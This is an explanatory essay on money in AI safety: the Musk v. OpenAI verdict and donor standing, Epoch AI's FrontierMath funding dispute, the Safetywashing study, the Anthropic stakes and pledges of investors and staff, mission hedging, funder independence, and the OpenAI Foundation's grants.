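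On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took about two hours to reject Musk's claims, and the judge agreed with them. Fortune (2026) reported that they found only that Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. According to the Free Press Journal, he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense. To meet even the longer limit, Musk must have had no good reason to suspect a breach before August 2021. He said that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he learned how much only in 2023. But he had publicly complained in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI, which probably weakened his case.

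Musk announced that he would appeal. Other parts of the case are unfinished, so he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one the day after the verdict. As of 10 August 2026, she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's legal review of the case, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. In July the judge appointed a retired federal judge to mediate. NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* lists antitrust claims by Musk and harassment counterclaims by Altman as still unresolved.

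### What a donor can enforce afterwards

American donors usually can't sue a charity for changing course, Sam Brunson, a law professor at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026) before the trial. ProMarket (2024) had argued that Musk was the wrong person to bring the case, because normally only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue over such a change.

In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers ruled more favorably to donors, holding that someone who gives money for a specific charitable purpose has a special interest in seeing the charity carry it out, and so may sue. She relied partly on a California case about a donor who paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The donor had specified that the money would go to another medical school if UCLA did not meet the conditions, and the court let the donor sue when UCLA failed to appoint a qualified person.

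OpenAI also argued that Musk had given up his rights because much of his money passed through donor-advised funds. The judge rejected this too, because accepting it would make many charitable gifts harder to enforce. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an appeal could still change it. McLaughlin's *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts in the 21st Century* finds that the law is moving in donors' favour, but haphazardly, so that similar gifts can come under different rules.

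The ruling also explains why Open Philanthropy would have had a weak case. A gift to a charity can create a charitable trust if it is for something specific, such as medical research, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI general support. Its protection came from Karnofsky's board seat, because a director can challenge fellow directors in court when a donor cannot. It lost that protection when he resigned.

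| Form of control | Example | What it gives the donor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Open Philanthropy at OpenAI | Information, a vote and a director's legal rights | Ends when the director leaves |
| Written purpose with a fallback recipient | The UCLA professorship | A clear breach to sue over, and somewhere else for the money to go | Takes time and a willing court |
| Payment in stages | Musk's quarterly gifts | A quick way to object | Weakens once the charity finds richer funders |
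| Understanding by email or conversation | Musk's claim that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit | An argument for a jury | Both sides can remember it differently |

A written agreement is better than an exchange of emails, but it may not be enough. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* warns that courts don't always treat gift agreements as binding contracts. The Roundtable, which defends donors' interests, is promoting a model law that would give donors a clearer right to sue.

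Even with that right, few donors would spend years in court over money they had already given away. Musk had a huge fortune and a rival company, so he had unusual reasons to try. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that it is difficult to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. Public officials have more power, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI before it restructured in 2025.

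### Epoch AI and the benchmark OpenAI bought

An AI company can also pay a group that safety donors support. Epoch AI studies how fast AI is improving and why, and Open Philanthropy was its main funder for years. Luke Muehlhauser says in Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) that Coefficient Giving often uses Epoch's figures to estimate how soon transformative AI might arrive.

AI companies use the same research. Google DeepMind paid Epoch to help develop a way to compare models that had taken different tests. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, says the company uses this method to understand its unreleased models and may extend it to predict dangerous capabilities. A company could use the same method to decide which model to release and which to make safer.

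The main controversy was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Critics complained that the contributors never had a chance to refuse, and that nobody could be sure the score was fair.

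Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch also held back some problems to check the results. The public version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The result shows why people wanted an independent test, but it doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power.

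Epoch has since become more open. It discloses that OpenAI commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, 20 of which Epoch holds back. It also now publishes its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. In 2025 it raised $10.3 million from donors and collaborators and worked on 13 commissioned projects and consultations. Its clients included xAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute.

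Disclosure does not address the objection that a safety-funded group is helping companies to improve their models. A company can use a hard test to choose between two versions of a model even if it never trains on the answers. But companies can already test their own models, while governments and the public have few ways to measure AI, so Epoch's public work probably helps outsiders more than it helps the companies. This defence is weakest for FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI presumably paid for because it couldn't easily produce them itself.

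### The people who left to automate work

In April 2025, Besiroglu left Epoch with two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found Mechanize. The company's stated aim is to automate all work. It builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train and test their models on ordinary jobs. Its investors include Patrick Collison, who also gave to the Abundance and Growth Fund.

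Some safety advocates were angry because they felt that donors who wanted to reduce the danger had paid for the knowledge and reputation that the founders were now using to speed AI up. Besiroglu answered that automation would make people much richer, and that even if wages fell, people could have other income, such as dividends and welfare payments. The founders have also argued that full automation is coming whatever any one company does. If that is right, Mechanize does little harm by speeding it up, but it also can't claim much credit for the wealth that automation brings.

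Donors could not easily have prevented this. A grant can restrict what an organisation does with the money, but not where its employees work later. The three men could probably have found well-paid jobs in AI without ever working at Epoch, so the donors' contribution may have been small. The case is still a reason to ask what a group's senior staff believe about AI before funding the group, since Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI down well before he left.

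The board seat at OpenAI and the staff of Epoch raise different problems for a funder. Open Philanthropy knew in 2017 that it was paying a company-like laboratory to advance AI, and judged that the influence it would gain justified the grant. Epoch's donors were paying for research and did not intend to help advance AI in exchange for influence.

### When safety research makes models better

Some safety research makes models more capable even when everyone does what the donor intended. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Leike and others, who were doing safety research, showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and in 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more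 than 100 times larger. It then used the method to train ChatGPT, which became a major commercial success.

*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and several universities, tried to measure how far the two overlap. The title is their word for presenting improvements in capabilities as progress on safety. They collected the results of dozens of language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capabilities score for each model:

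C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

Each *z* is a model's result on one test, adjusted so that all tests use the same scale. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to choose the weights *w* so that C captured as much of the variation among the models as possible. They then ranked the models by C and by their results on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

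The correlation with capabilities was about 0.8 for several popular safety tests, including one of moral judgement and one of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This means that capabilities account for about 64% of the variation in the safety ranking. Tests of social bias and of resistance to attempts to get around safeguards correlated much less with capabilities. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models answered more questions correctly and were therefore more dangerous.

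If models get better at a safety test because companies make them more capable, a donor who funds progress on that test is mostly paying for something the companies would have produced anyway. Ren and his colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely safety scores correlate with capability and concentrate on problems that greater capability doesn't solve. This is similar to Buterin's approach of choosing work that increases protection more than danger.

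The correlations come from comparing existing models, so funders can't use them to predict the effect of funding a particular project. A project could improve a model's honesty without affecting its other abilities, even if honesty and ability usually rise together. The study also came out before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so newer models might give different results. A funder who refused everything that improves capabilities would also have turned down the 2017 research on human preferences, which made language models both more useful and more truthful.

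## Safety donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

Donors can also help build AI by investing in the companies that develop it. Some of the largest safety donors did this early, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was a small laboratory. Their shares can now pay for far more safety work than the money they invested would have. But people who own such shares get richer when AI companies do well, which gives them a reason to be lenient with those companies. The sums involved became much larger on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market.

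### Moskovitz and Tuna

Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and was already funding AI safety when he joined Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes India estimated its value at about $500 million in mid-November that year. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and hoped to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, because the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for it in 2017 was a gift.

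The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic's value has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, so the stake may be worth about $2 billion if the nonprofit has kept all the shares. That would be about a tenth of the $21 billion that Forbes India counted in Moskovitz's own fortune and Good Ventures together, so most of what the couple can give doesn't depend on Anthropic.

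### Jaan Tallinn

Tallinn's fortune depends much more heavily on Anthropic. He led the 2021 funding round, invested again in 2022 and put in about $60 million in total, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*. At the price Anthropic set for its listing, his shares were worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid. Forbes puts his fortune at a little over $20 billion, so about three quarters of it is in Anthropic. According to Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*, he had not disclosed his exact stake before the listing, so these figures are estimates.

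He had earlier invested in DeepMind, which Google later bought. He told an Estonian newspaper that he tries to invest in AI companies so that he can be present and talk to the people there. He acknowledged to *The Wall Street Journal* that while it was great to have a company focused on safety, funding one also spread the technology he was afraid of.

Tallinn has paid for AI safety projects for years (Forbes.kz, *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером*, 2026). He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. If governments adopted that ban, his shares would probably lose much of their value.

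### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. Each holds about 240 million shares, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). At the listing price of $83, their combined 1.68 billion shares were worth $139 billion, so the promised 80% was worth about $112 billion.

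The founders could change their minds about their pledges, which Anthropic describes in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They also can't sell their shares yet because of a lock-up, a period after a listing when earlier shareholders have agreed not to sell. It lasts up to a year for most of the founders' shares and up to 180 days for most other holders.

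About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme. The company matches each share from a longer-serving employee with three more, and each share from a newer employee with one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would bring another $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. The company would therefore give about $2.30 for each dollar pledged, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must qualify for the three-for-one rate.

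The company also has a Public Benefit Fund, announced in October 2026, which it owns outright and which holds 5% of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported is the listing price. The next addition would come at about $124.50 a share.

The table values each holding at $83. The figures for staff and the company match are TechCrunch's estimates, adjusted to that price.

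| Holder | Value at $83 a share | What could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $15.6 billion | He decides how much to give |
| Seven founders, pledged part | $112 billion | They can revoke the pledge |
| Employees, pledged part | about $20 billion | Some may not fulfil their pledges |
| Company match | about $46 billion | Falls if staff give less |
| Public Benefit Fund | about $70 billion | Anthropic controls the spending |

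### How donor-advised funds work

Many employees will probably give through donor-advised funds, and Anthropic works with companies that provide them. A donor who puts shares into one of these charity-run accounts usually gets the tax benefit immediately and can recommend grants later. The donor can't take the money back, but the law sets no deadline for it to reach a working charity.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, called these funds a scandal in a July 2026 debate with Alexander Berger, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. He complained that the charities running them earn fees on the money they hold, which gives them a reason to keep it invested. Berger replied that the funds pay out around 20% of their assets a year, compared with the 5% that private foundations typically pay. Reich accepted that industry figures are in this range but said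 donors vary widely, with some emptying their accounts within a few years and others leaving the money there for life.

The delay in spending may matter more to safety donors than the tax rules. A donor who expects transformative AI within five years gains little from a fund that spends most of its money after that.

### What the forecasts assume

In May 2026, Ransohoff, who works on public goods at Stripe, predicted in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that hundreds of billions of dollars would soon become available for giving. Smith reports that her total was $370 billion, assuming that both OpenAI and Anthropic would list their shares. The OpenAI Foundation's stake accounted for about $220 billion at the valuation of the time, and the other $150 billion or so was mainly from Anthropic's founders and staff.

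Berger said in July that the figure was closer to $400 billion at that month's valuations. Anthropic's listing supports his estimate. At $83 a share, the pledges by founders and staff, with the company's match, were worth about $178 billion. Adding the same $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation gives just under $400 billion. The total is nearly $470 billion with the Public Benefit Fund, which didn't exist when the two forecasts appeared.

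TechCrunch's widely quoted figure of $156 billion is lower because it covers only the Public Benefit Fund, the employees and the match, and leaves out the OpenAI Foundation and the founders' pledges. Most of the difference between these numbers comes from share prices and from what each person counted, not from different views about how generous the donors will be.

The donors' annual spending is much less certain. Ransohoff assumed they would spend 10% of their assets, or about $40 billion a year from $400 billion. Berger thought that was reasonable but warned that the range of possible outcomes was very wide. Reich pointed out that rich Americans have historically given only 1% to 1.5% a year. At 1.5%, the donors would give $6 billion a year, less than a sixth of Ransohoff's figure.

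Reich also gave a reason the forecast might be too low. Many of these donors believe that AI will soon transform the world and that there may be less need for charity afterwards. If they act on that belief, they should spend very fast. The argument is good, but it applies only to donors who hold the belief strongly enough to give up control of their money while they are young.

### The theory of mission hedging

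A safety donor may have a reason to keep AI shares. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Roth Tran, then an economist at the US Federal Reserve, asked how much a foundation should invest in a company whose business it opposes. Most foundations either sell such shares or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. She showed that some foundations would do better to buy more of these shares, a strategy she called mission hedging.

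Her example is a foundation that fights lung cancer. If more people smoke than expected, tobacco companies make more money and the foundation has more work to do, so owning tobacco shares would make it richer when it needs more money. If smoking falls, the shares lose value, but the foundation also needs less.

In her model, a foundation first chooses its investments. Then something happens that changes both the amount of harm in the world and the value of the investments, and the foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Applied to a donor choosing between AI shares and a safe asset, and counting the result per dollar moved into the shares, her main equation becomes:

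Gain = Cov(v, r_AI − r_safe) + E[v] × E[r_AI − r_safe]

Here *v* is the good that one more dollar of spending would do, *r* is the return on each investment, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. The covariance, Cov, is positive if AI shares tend to do better than the safe asset when a dollar does more good. The second part of the equation is the ordinary financial advantage of one investment over the other. A foundation that ignores the first part will usually buy too few shares in the companies it opposes.

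The strategy works only if money does more good when there is more harm to fight. Roth Tran gives two ways this could happen. Each additional bit of harm may be worse than the last, as when a species loses the final part of its habitat. Or the foundation's work may remove a fixed share of the harm. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades 5% of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

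### A worked example with fast and slow AI

Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. AI shares double in value if progress is fast and lose half their value if it is slow. A safe asset grows by a quarter in both cases. Both investments have the same average return, since half of 2 plus half of 0.5 is 1.25. The second part of Roth Tran's equation is therefore zero, and only the covariance matters.

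Now suppose that a dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if AI is fast and 1 unit if it is slow, perhaps because there are more dangerous systems to test. For each dollar invested, the expected good is:

- AI shares: ½ × 2 × 3 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 3.25
- Safe asset: ½ × 1.25 × 3 + ½ × 1.25 × 1 = 2.5

The shares do 30% more good, although they are no better as an investment. But the money may come too late. If AI advances so fast that nobody has time to train researchers or finish experiments, a dollar might do only 0.5 units of good in the fast case, against 1 in the slow one:

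- AI shares: ½ × 2 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75
- Safe asset: ½ × 1.25 × 0.5 + ½ × 1.25 × 1 ≈ 0.94

With these returns, the advantage of the shares is always 0.375 times the difference between the value of a dollar in the fast case and its value in the slow case. A donor therefore only needs to know in which case an extra dollar would do more good, not whether AI will be fast, though both are hard to judge.

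The lock-up makes Anthropic's founders more likely to donate late. If AI became dangerous within a year, they might be extremely rich on paper but unable to sell most of their shares until the important decisions had been made.

### Why the hedge may fail for AI

A donor's best choice of investment also depends on what other donors hold. If most safety money comes from people with AI shares, the field will have much more money if AI advances quickly than if it advances slowly. Suppose the need for safety work is three times as great in the fast case, but the field has four times as much money because everyone's shares doubled instead of halving. There is then less need per dollar in the fast case, so an additional donor should hold the safe asset. This seems a fairly realistic description of AI safety now that Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged so much stock.

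A single company's share price is also a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. If a less careful competitor overtook Anthropic, the danger could rise while Anthropic's shares fell, and safety donors would lose money just when they needed it. Donors who held shares in several AI companies would avoid part of this problem. On 23 November, the Nasdaq, a US share index with many technology companies, rose by about 6% while Anthropic fell by 1.4%.

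Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that her approach was "a specific strategy for specific foundations", and that she wasn't arguing against selling objectionable shares in general. She found that foundations don't generally use it. The theory might give some of these donors a reason to keep their shares, but it doesn't explain how they came to own them. Tallinn and Moskovitz gave other reasons for investing, and Anthropic's founders got their shares by starting the company.

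### Whether the investment speeds up AI

If buying shares in an AI company makes AI more dangerous, the hedge adds to the harm it is meant to help address. Roth Tran thinks this effect is usually small. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, not the company. The purchase can raise the share price a little, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later. But when companies joined the S&P 500, a leading US share index, and every fund that follows the index had to buy their shares, studies found price effects of at most about 3%. One model of polluting companies suggested that at least 20% of investors would have to refuse to invest before the companies changed what they did.

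A good defence of keeping Anthropic shares today is that Tallinn's stake is only about 1% of the company, and selling it wouldn't remove any computers from Anthropic's data centres.

This argument is a poor defence of the original investments. In 2021 and 2022 the money went directly to Anthropic, which used it to build models. Tuna says that Moskovitz invested before it was obvious that AI laboratories would make money. If so, ordinary investors may not have been ready to replace him, and his investment probably made more difference to how fast Anthropic grew. The dispute over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was also about how much difference the money made.

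Supporters of the investments can reply that without them there would have been one fewer careful company at the frontier. The strength of that defense depends on whether Anthropic has made its competitors safer or only given them another company to race against. The rise in its share price isn't evidence either way, since investors would value a successful company highly in both cases.

Staff at AI companies affect the pace of AI more through their work than through their investments. An engineer who joins Anthropic speeds up AI directly. At the higher match rate, an employee who gives $100,000 of shares sends $400,000 to charity, including the match. The match can raise money for safety, but it may also help recruit people to build AI by making the job more attractive to those who want to do good.

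### Whether donors and charities will criticise the companies

Critics expect the new donors to avoid groups that threaten their companies. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who predicted that they would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The accusation is hard to test from outside, because a funder could also turn down PauseAI US if it thought that a pause wouldn't work or that protests were a poor use of money.

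Tallinn is the best evidence against the critics. The institute he helped to found asked laboratories, including one he owned a large part of, to stop training more powerful models. But he is only one investor, and an unusually independent one. He doesn't work at the company, so he doesn't face the pressure an employee may feel from having a manager, colleagues and more shares still to earn.

Charities may also censor themselves, even if no donor asks them to. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and says the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy after joining the company, pointed out that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for the groups that might do these reviews. Suppose a group with a $10 million budget gets $6 million from Anthropic's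 staff. It owns no shares, so it meets the rule, but a harsh report could cost it most of its income.

The risk would be smaller if the $6 million came from 300 people deciding independently, since they are unlikely to all stop giving at once. Some of them probably took their jobs because they feared AI, and may want the reviews to be strict. But many staff belong to the same social circles as the reviewers and use the same advisers. A reviewer could protect itself better by limiting the share of its budget that comes from employees of any one company.

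Journalism has the same problem. Transformer, which reported these worries, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

### Safeguards that donors have adopted

Moskovitz and Tuna gave up personal ownership of their Anthropic stake, so they can no longer get richer from it. But their philanthropy still benefits from Anthropic's success, because a higher share price gives them more money for the causes they support. The arrangement would be easier to judge if they named the nonprofit holding the stake and explained who decides when to sell.

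In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its occasional investments in for-profit companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. It will now normally give any shares to a malaria charity as soon as it receives them. According to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy credibly independent. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies it funds.

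The rule works well as a safeguard against personal or institutional profit, but a weaker connection remains. Coefficient Giving has supported the malaria charity for 15 years. If the shares raised $100 million for mosquito nets, Coefficient Giving could cut its own grants for nets by that amount and spend the money on something else. The charity is warning its other donors that the shares won't produce cash for some time.

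The rule is nearly the opposite of mission hedging, because when the companies do well, the profit goes to fighting malaria, whatever AI safety needs at the time. Coefficient Giving has in effect chosen independence over the hedge. This seems right for a group that advises governments on AI, because officials will trust its advice less if they think it has money at stake. Tallinn and Anthropic's staff have less to gain from such a rule, since the source of their wealth is already well known.

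### The debate about a crash

By September 2026, some observers worried that safety work would come to depend on the share prices of the companies it is supposed to check. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, wrote that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Her example was Redwood Research, which relies on a large grant from Coefficient Giving.

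Her claim describes the field's future better than its present. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune, so a fall in Anthropic's shares would not by itself end Redwood's grant. But funding plans already depend on the new wealth. When Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July, it said it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Critics of that decision worried that the two largest funders in effective altruism would now depend on the same volatile source.

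The amounts can change quickly. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculated that, at the closing price, the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund were worth $12 billion less than when TechCrunch made its estimate on the first day.

Even if the shares crashed to $40, the founders' pledges would still be worth about $54 billion, many times what the whole field of AI safety spends in a year. The greater danger is that organisations will hire staff and sign leases expecting gifts that arrive late or never. This happened to effective altruist charities in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and his Future Fund could not pay the grants it had promised.

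Jeff Kaufman, who leads pathogen detection work at SecureBio, thinks Anthropic's donors are a safer source of funding than Bankman-Fried was. Anthropic sells a real product, and a fall in its share price would not force charities to return past gifts, as some had to after the FTX fraud. Kaufman also argues that donors who expect this money to arrive should give sooner, because a dollar will do more good before it arrives than after. That is sensible if the money comes, but if it doesn't, donors who followed his advice will have less left to help charities through the shortage.

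Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press in a report carried by KSL that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one funder. He hopes for more medium-sized donors. More donors would help less if most of them work for the same company, because their wealth would rise and fall together.

Donors can do more to prevent the problem than charities can. They could sell some shares as soon as the lock-up ends and pay for several years of a charity's work in advance. A donor-advised fund can also protect the money from a later crash, but only if it sells the shares promptly and holds the proceeds in cash.

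### Where the money is going

The gifts Anthropic has announced so far are much smaller than its wealth would allow, and few are clearly for either safety or faster science. Canelakes lists four gifts. The company has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, which UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* describes as the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment. It pledged $150 million to place early-career people in nonprofits to help them use AI, and $50 million to San Francisco-area charities. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

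Only the last of these is clearly part of the safety agenda, and it makes up 9% of the total. None is mainly intended to speed up science or economic growth. The placements in nonprofits may also bring Anthropic new customers, so they are a form of marketing as well as charity.

The Public Benefit Fund could change this balance. It is meant to support research and other activities that increase AI's benefits for humanity, which could include medical research, safety work or direct payments to people who lose their jobs. Anthropic says it will publish more about how it will govern the fund but has not given a timetable for spending.

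Employees will probably give more to safety. TechCrunch's interviews with staff and institutions suggested that much of their money would go to AI safety research and groups associated with effective altruism. This fits their known interests, as nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer expects little of the money to reach groups that want to stop AI development.

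Berger expects unusually large increases in giving for AI safety and for beneficial uses of AI. But he thinks new donors will follow the advice of established grantmakers like his for well under half of the money.

Donors may find it hard to spend large sums on AI safety well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants, and that together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If donors gave $40 billion a year and a tenth of it went to AI safety, 60 grantmakers would each have to place about $67 million a year. They would also need to find people to do the work, which takes longer than approving a grant.

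## The OpenAI Foundation's money for cures and for resilience

A single nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI and holds about a quarter of the company, whereas Anthropic's founders and staff will each decide how to give away their own shares. The foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", its term for helping society withstand the risks of AI. Its wealth depends on OpenAI's success, and OpenAI's models pose some of those risks.

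### Who controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider a public mission as well as profit. The original nonprofit, which Musk and Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, became the OpenAI Foundation. It received a 26% stake, recently valued at about $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. A 26% stake alone wouldn't let a shareholder choose the whole board. The foundation's power comes from special rights, so it could probably sell many of its shares without losing control.

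The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring. They agreed not to, on conditions. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced these among others:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can order safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
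- The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but can't be a member of it.
- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including that chair, who were not also directors of the company.

The last condition was needed because Sam Altman and nearly all the other foundation directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising decisions they had helped to make. The exception was Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy, joined the foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, according to TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). He and Kolter are the two separate directors that Delaware required, and he joined about seven weeks before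 the deadline.

The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate nonprofit that "operates independently" of the company. It is legally separate, but only two of its directors, a small minority of the board, do not also sit on the company's board.

### How fast the foundation spends

The foundation's assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained. About $140 billion was equity in OpenAI, and the rest was rights to more shares. The foundation had started the year with about $14 million on hand. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that these assets make it the largest charity in the United States.

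The nonprofit had given away little money for years. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI created its for-profit business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

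The foundation announced the $25 billion commitment in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year for cures, resilience, jobs and community programmes (Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last 25 years. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the foundation's $167 billion in assets. Private foundations typically pay out 5% a year, which would be over $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation.

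A new funder has good reasons to start slowly. In August the foundation still had a small team and was hiring for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. It has since sped up. It approved $1 billion in commitments in eight months and had paid out several hundred million dollars by early December, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

### Grants for cures

Jacob Trefethen leads the foundation's life sciences programme. He previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving, which is also one of the main funders of AI safety.

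His programme began in April 2026 with $100 million for AI for Alzheimer's. It aims to map how the disease develops, find biological signs to use in diagnosis and trials, and match treatments to patients. Some of those treatments may be drugs already approved for other conditions.

The second round followed on 15 September, with more than $125 million for public datasets. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that AI has begun to contribute new results in mathematics because it can check some of them without collecting new data. In biology, they expect many of the remaining breakthroughs to need more measurements as well as better models. They give three examples of what the money will pay for:

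- OpenADMET will measure how small molecules move through the body, which is hard to predict and a common reason why drugs fail. It will then run competitions in which AI models have to predict results they haven't seen.
- CTD Commons will try to acquire the documents that companies compiled for regulators about failed or shelved drugs, and publish them. The Institute for Progress promoted a similar idea in its Launch Sequence.
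- The University of North Carolina will measure which targets appear on the surface of tumour cells and how strongly patients' immune systems react to them. Designers of personalised cancer vaccines currently have to infer much of this from genetic sequences.

Mahajan and Trefethen justify these grants with the public-goods argument, which is convincing here. A drug company would benefit from knowing why a competitor's drug failed, but the competitor gains nothing by sharing the reason.

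OpenAI may also gain, because good public data make AI models more useful to drug companies. But its competitors can use the same data, so the benefit to OpenAI is probably small. Open data can be dual use, since measurements of how molecules spread through the body could in principle help someone design a poison. The foundation's biosecurity staff could review such datasets before publication, and it would be useful to know whether they do.

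### Grants for resilience

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the resilience programme. In spring 2026 he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would soon share them publicly. On 1 October that essay was still the latest news from the programme on the OpenAI Foundation's home page. The foundation does not appear to have published a full list of recipients.

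The table shows the main amounts the foundation has announced.

| Programme | Announced | Amount | Purpose or recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Alzheimer's | April 2026 | $100 million | Understanding, diagnosing and treating the disease |
| Public Data for Health | September 2026 | over $125 million | OpenADMET, CTD Commons, the University of North Carolina and others |
| AI resilience | Spring 2026 | over $130 million, not yet final | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and young people |
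| Jobs and the economy | May 2026 | $250 million | Research, help for workers and ways to share the gains from AI |
| Community groups | December 2025 to October 2026 | $100 million | 208 groups in the first round and 163 in the latest |

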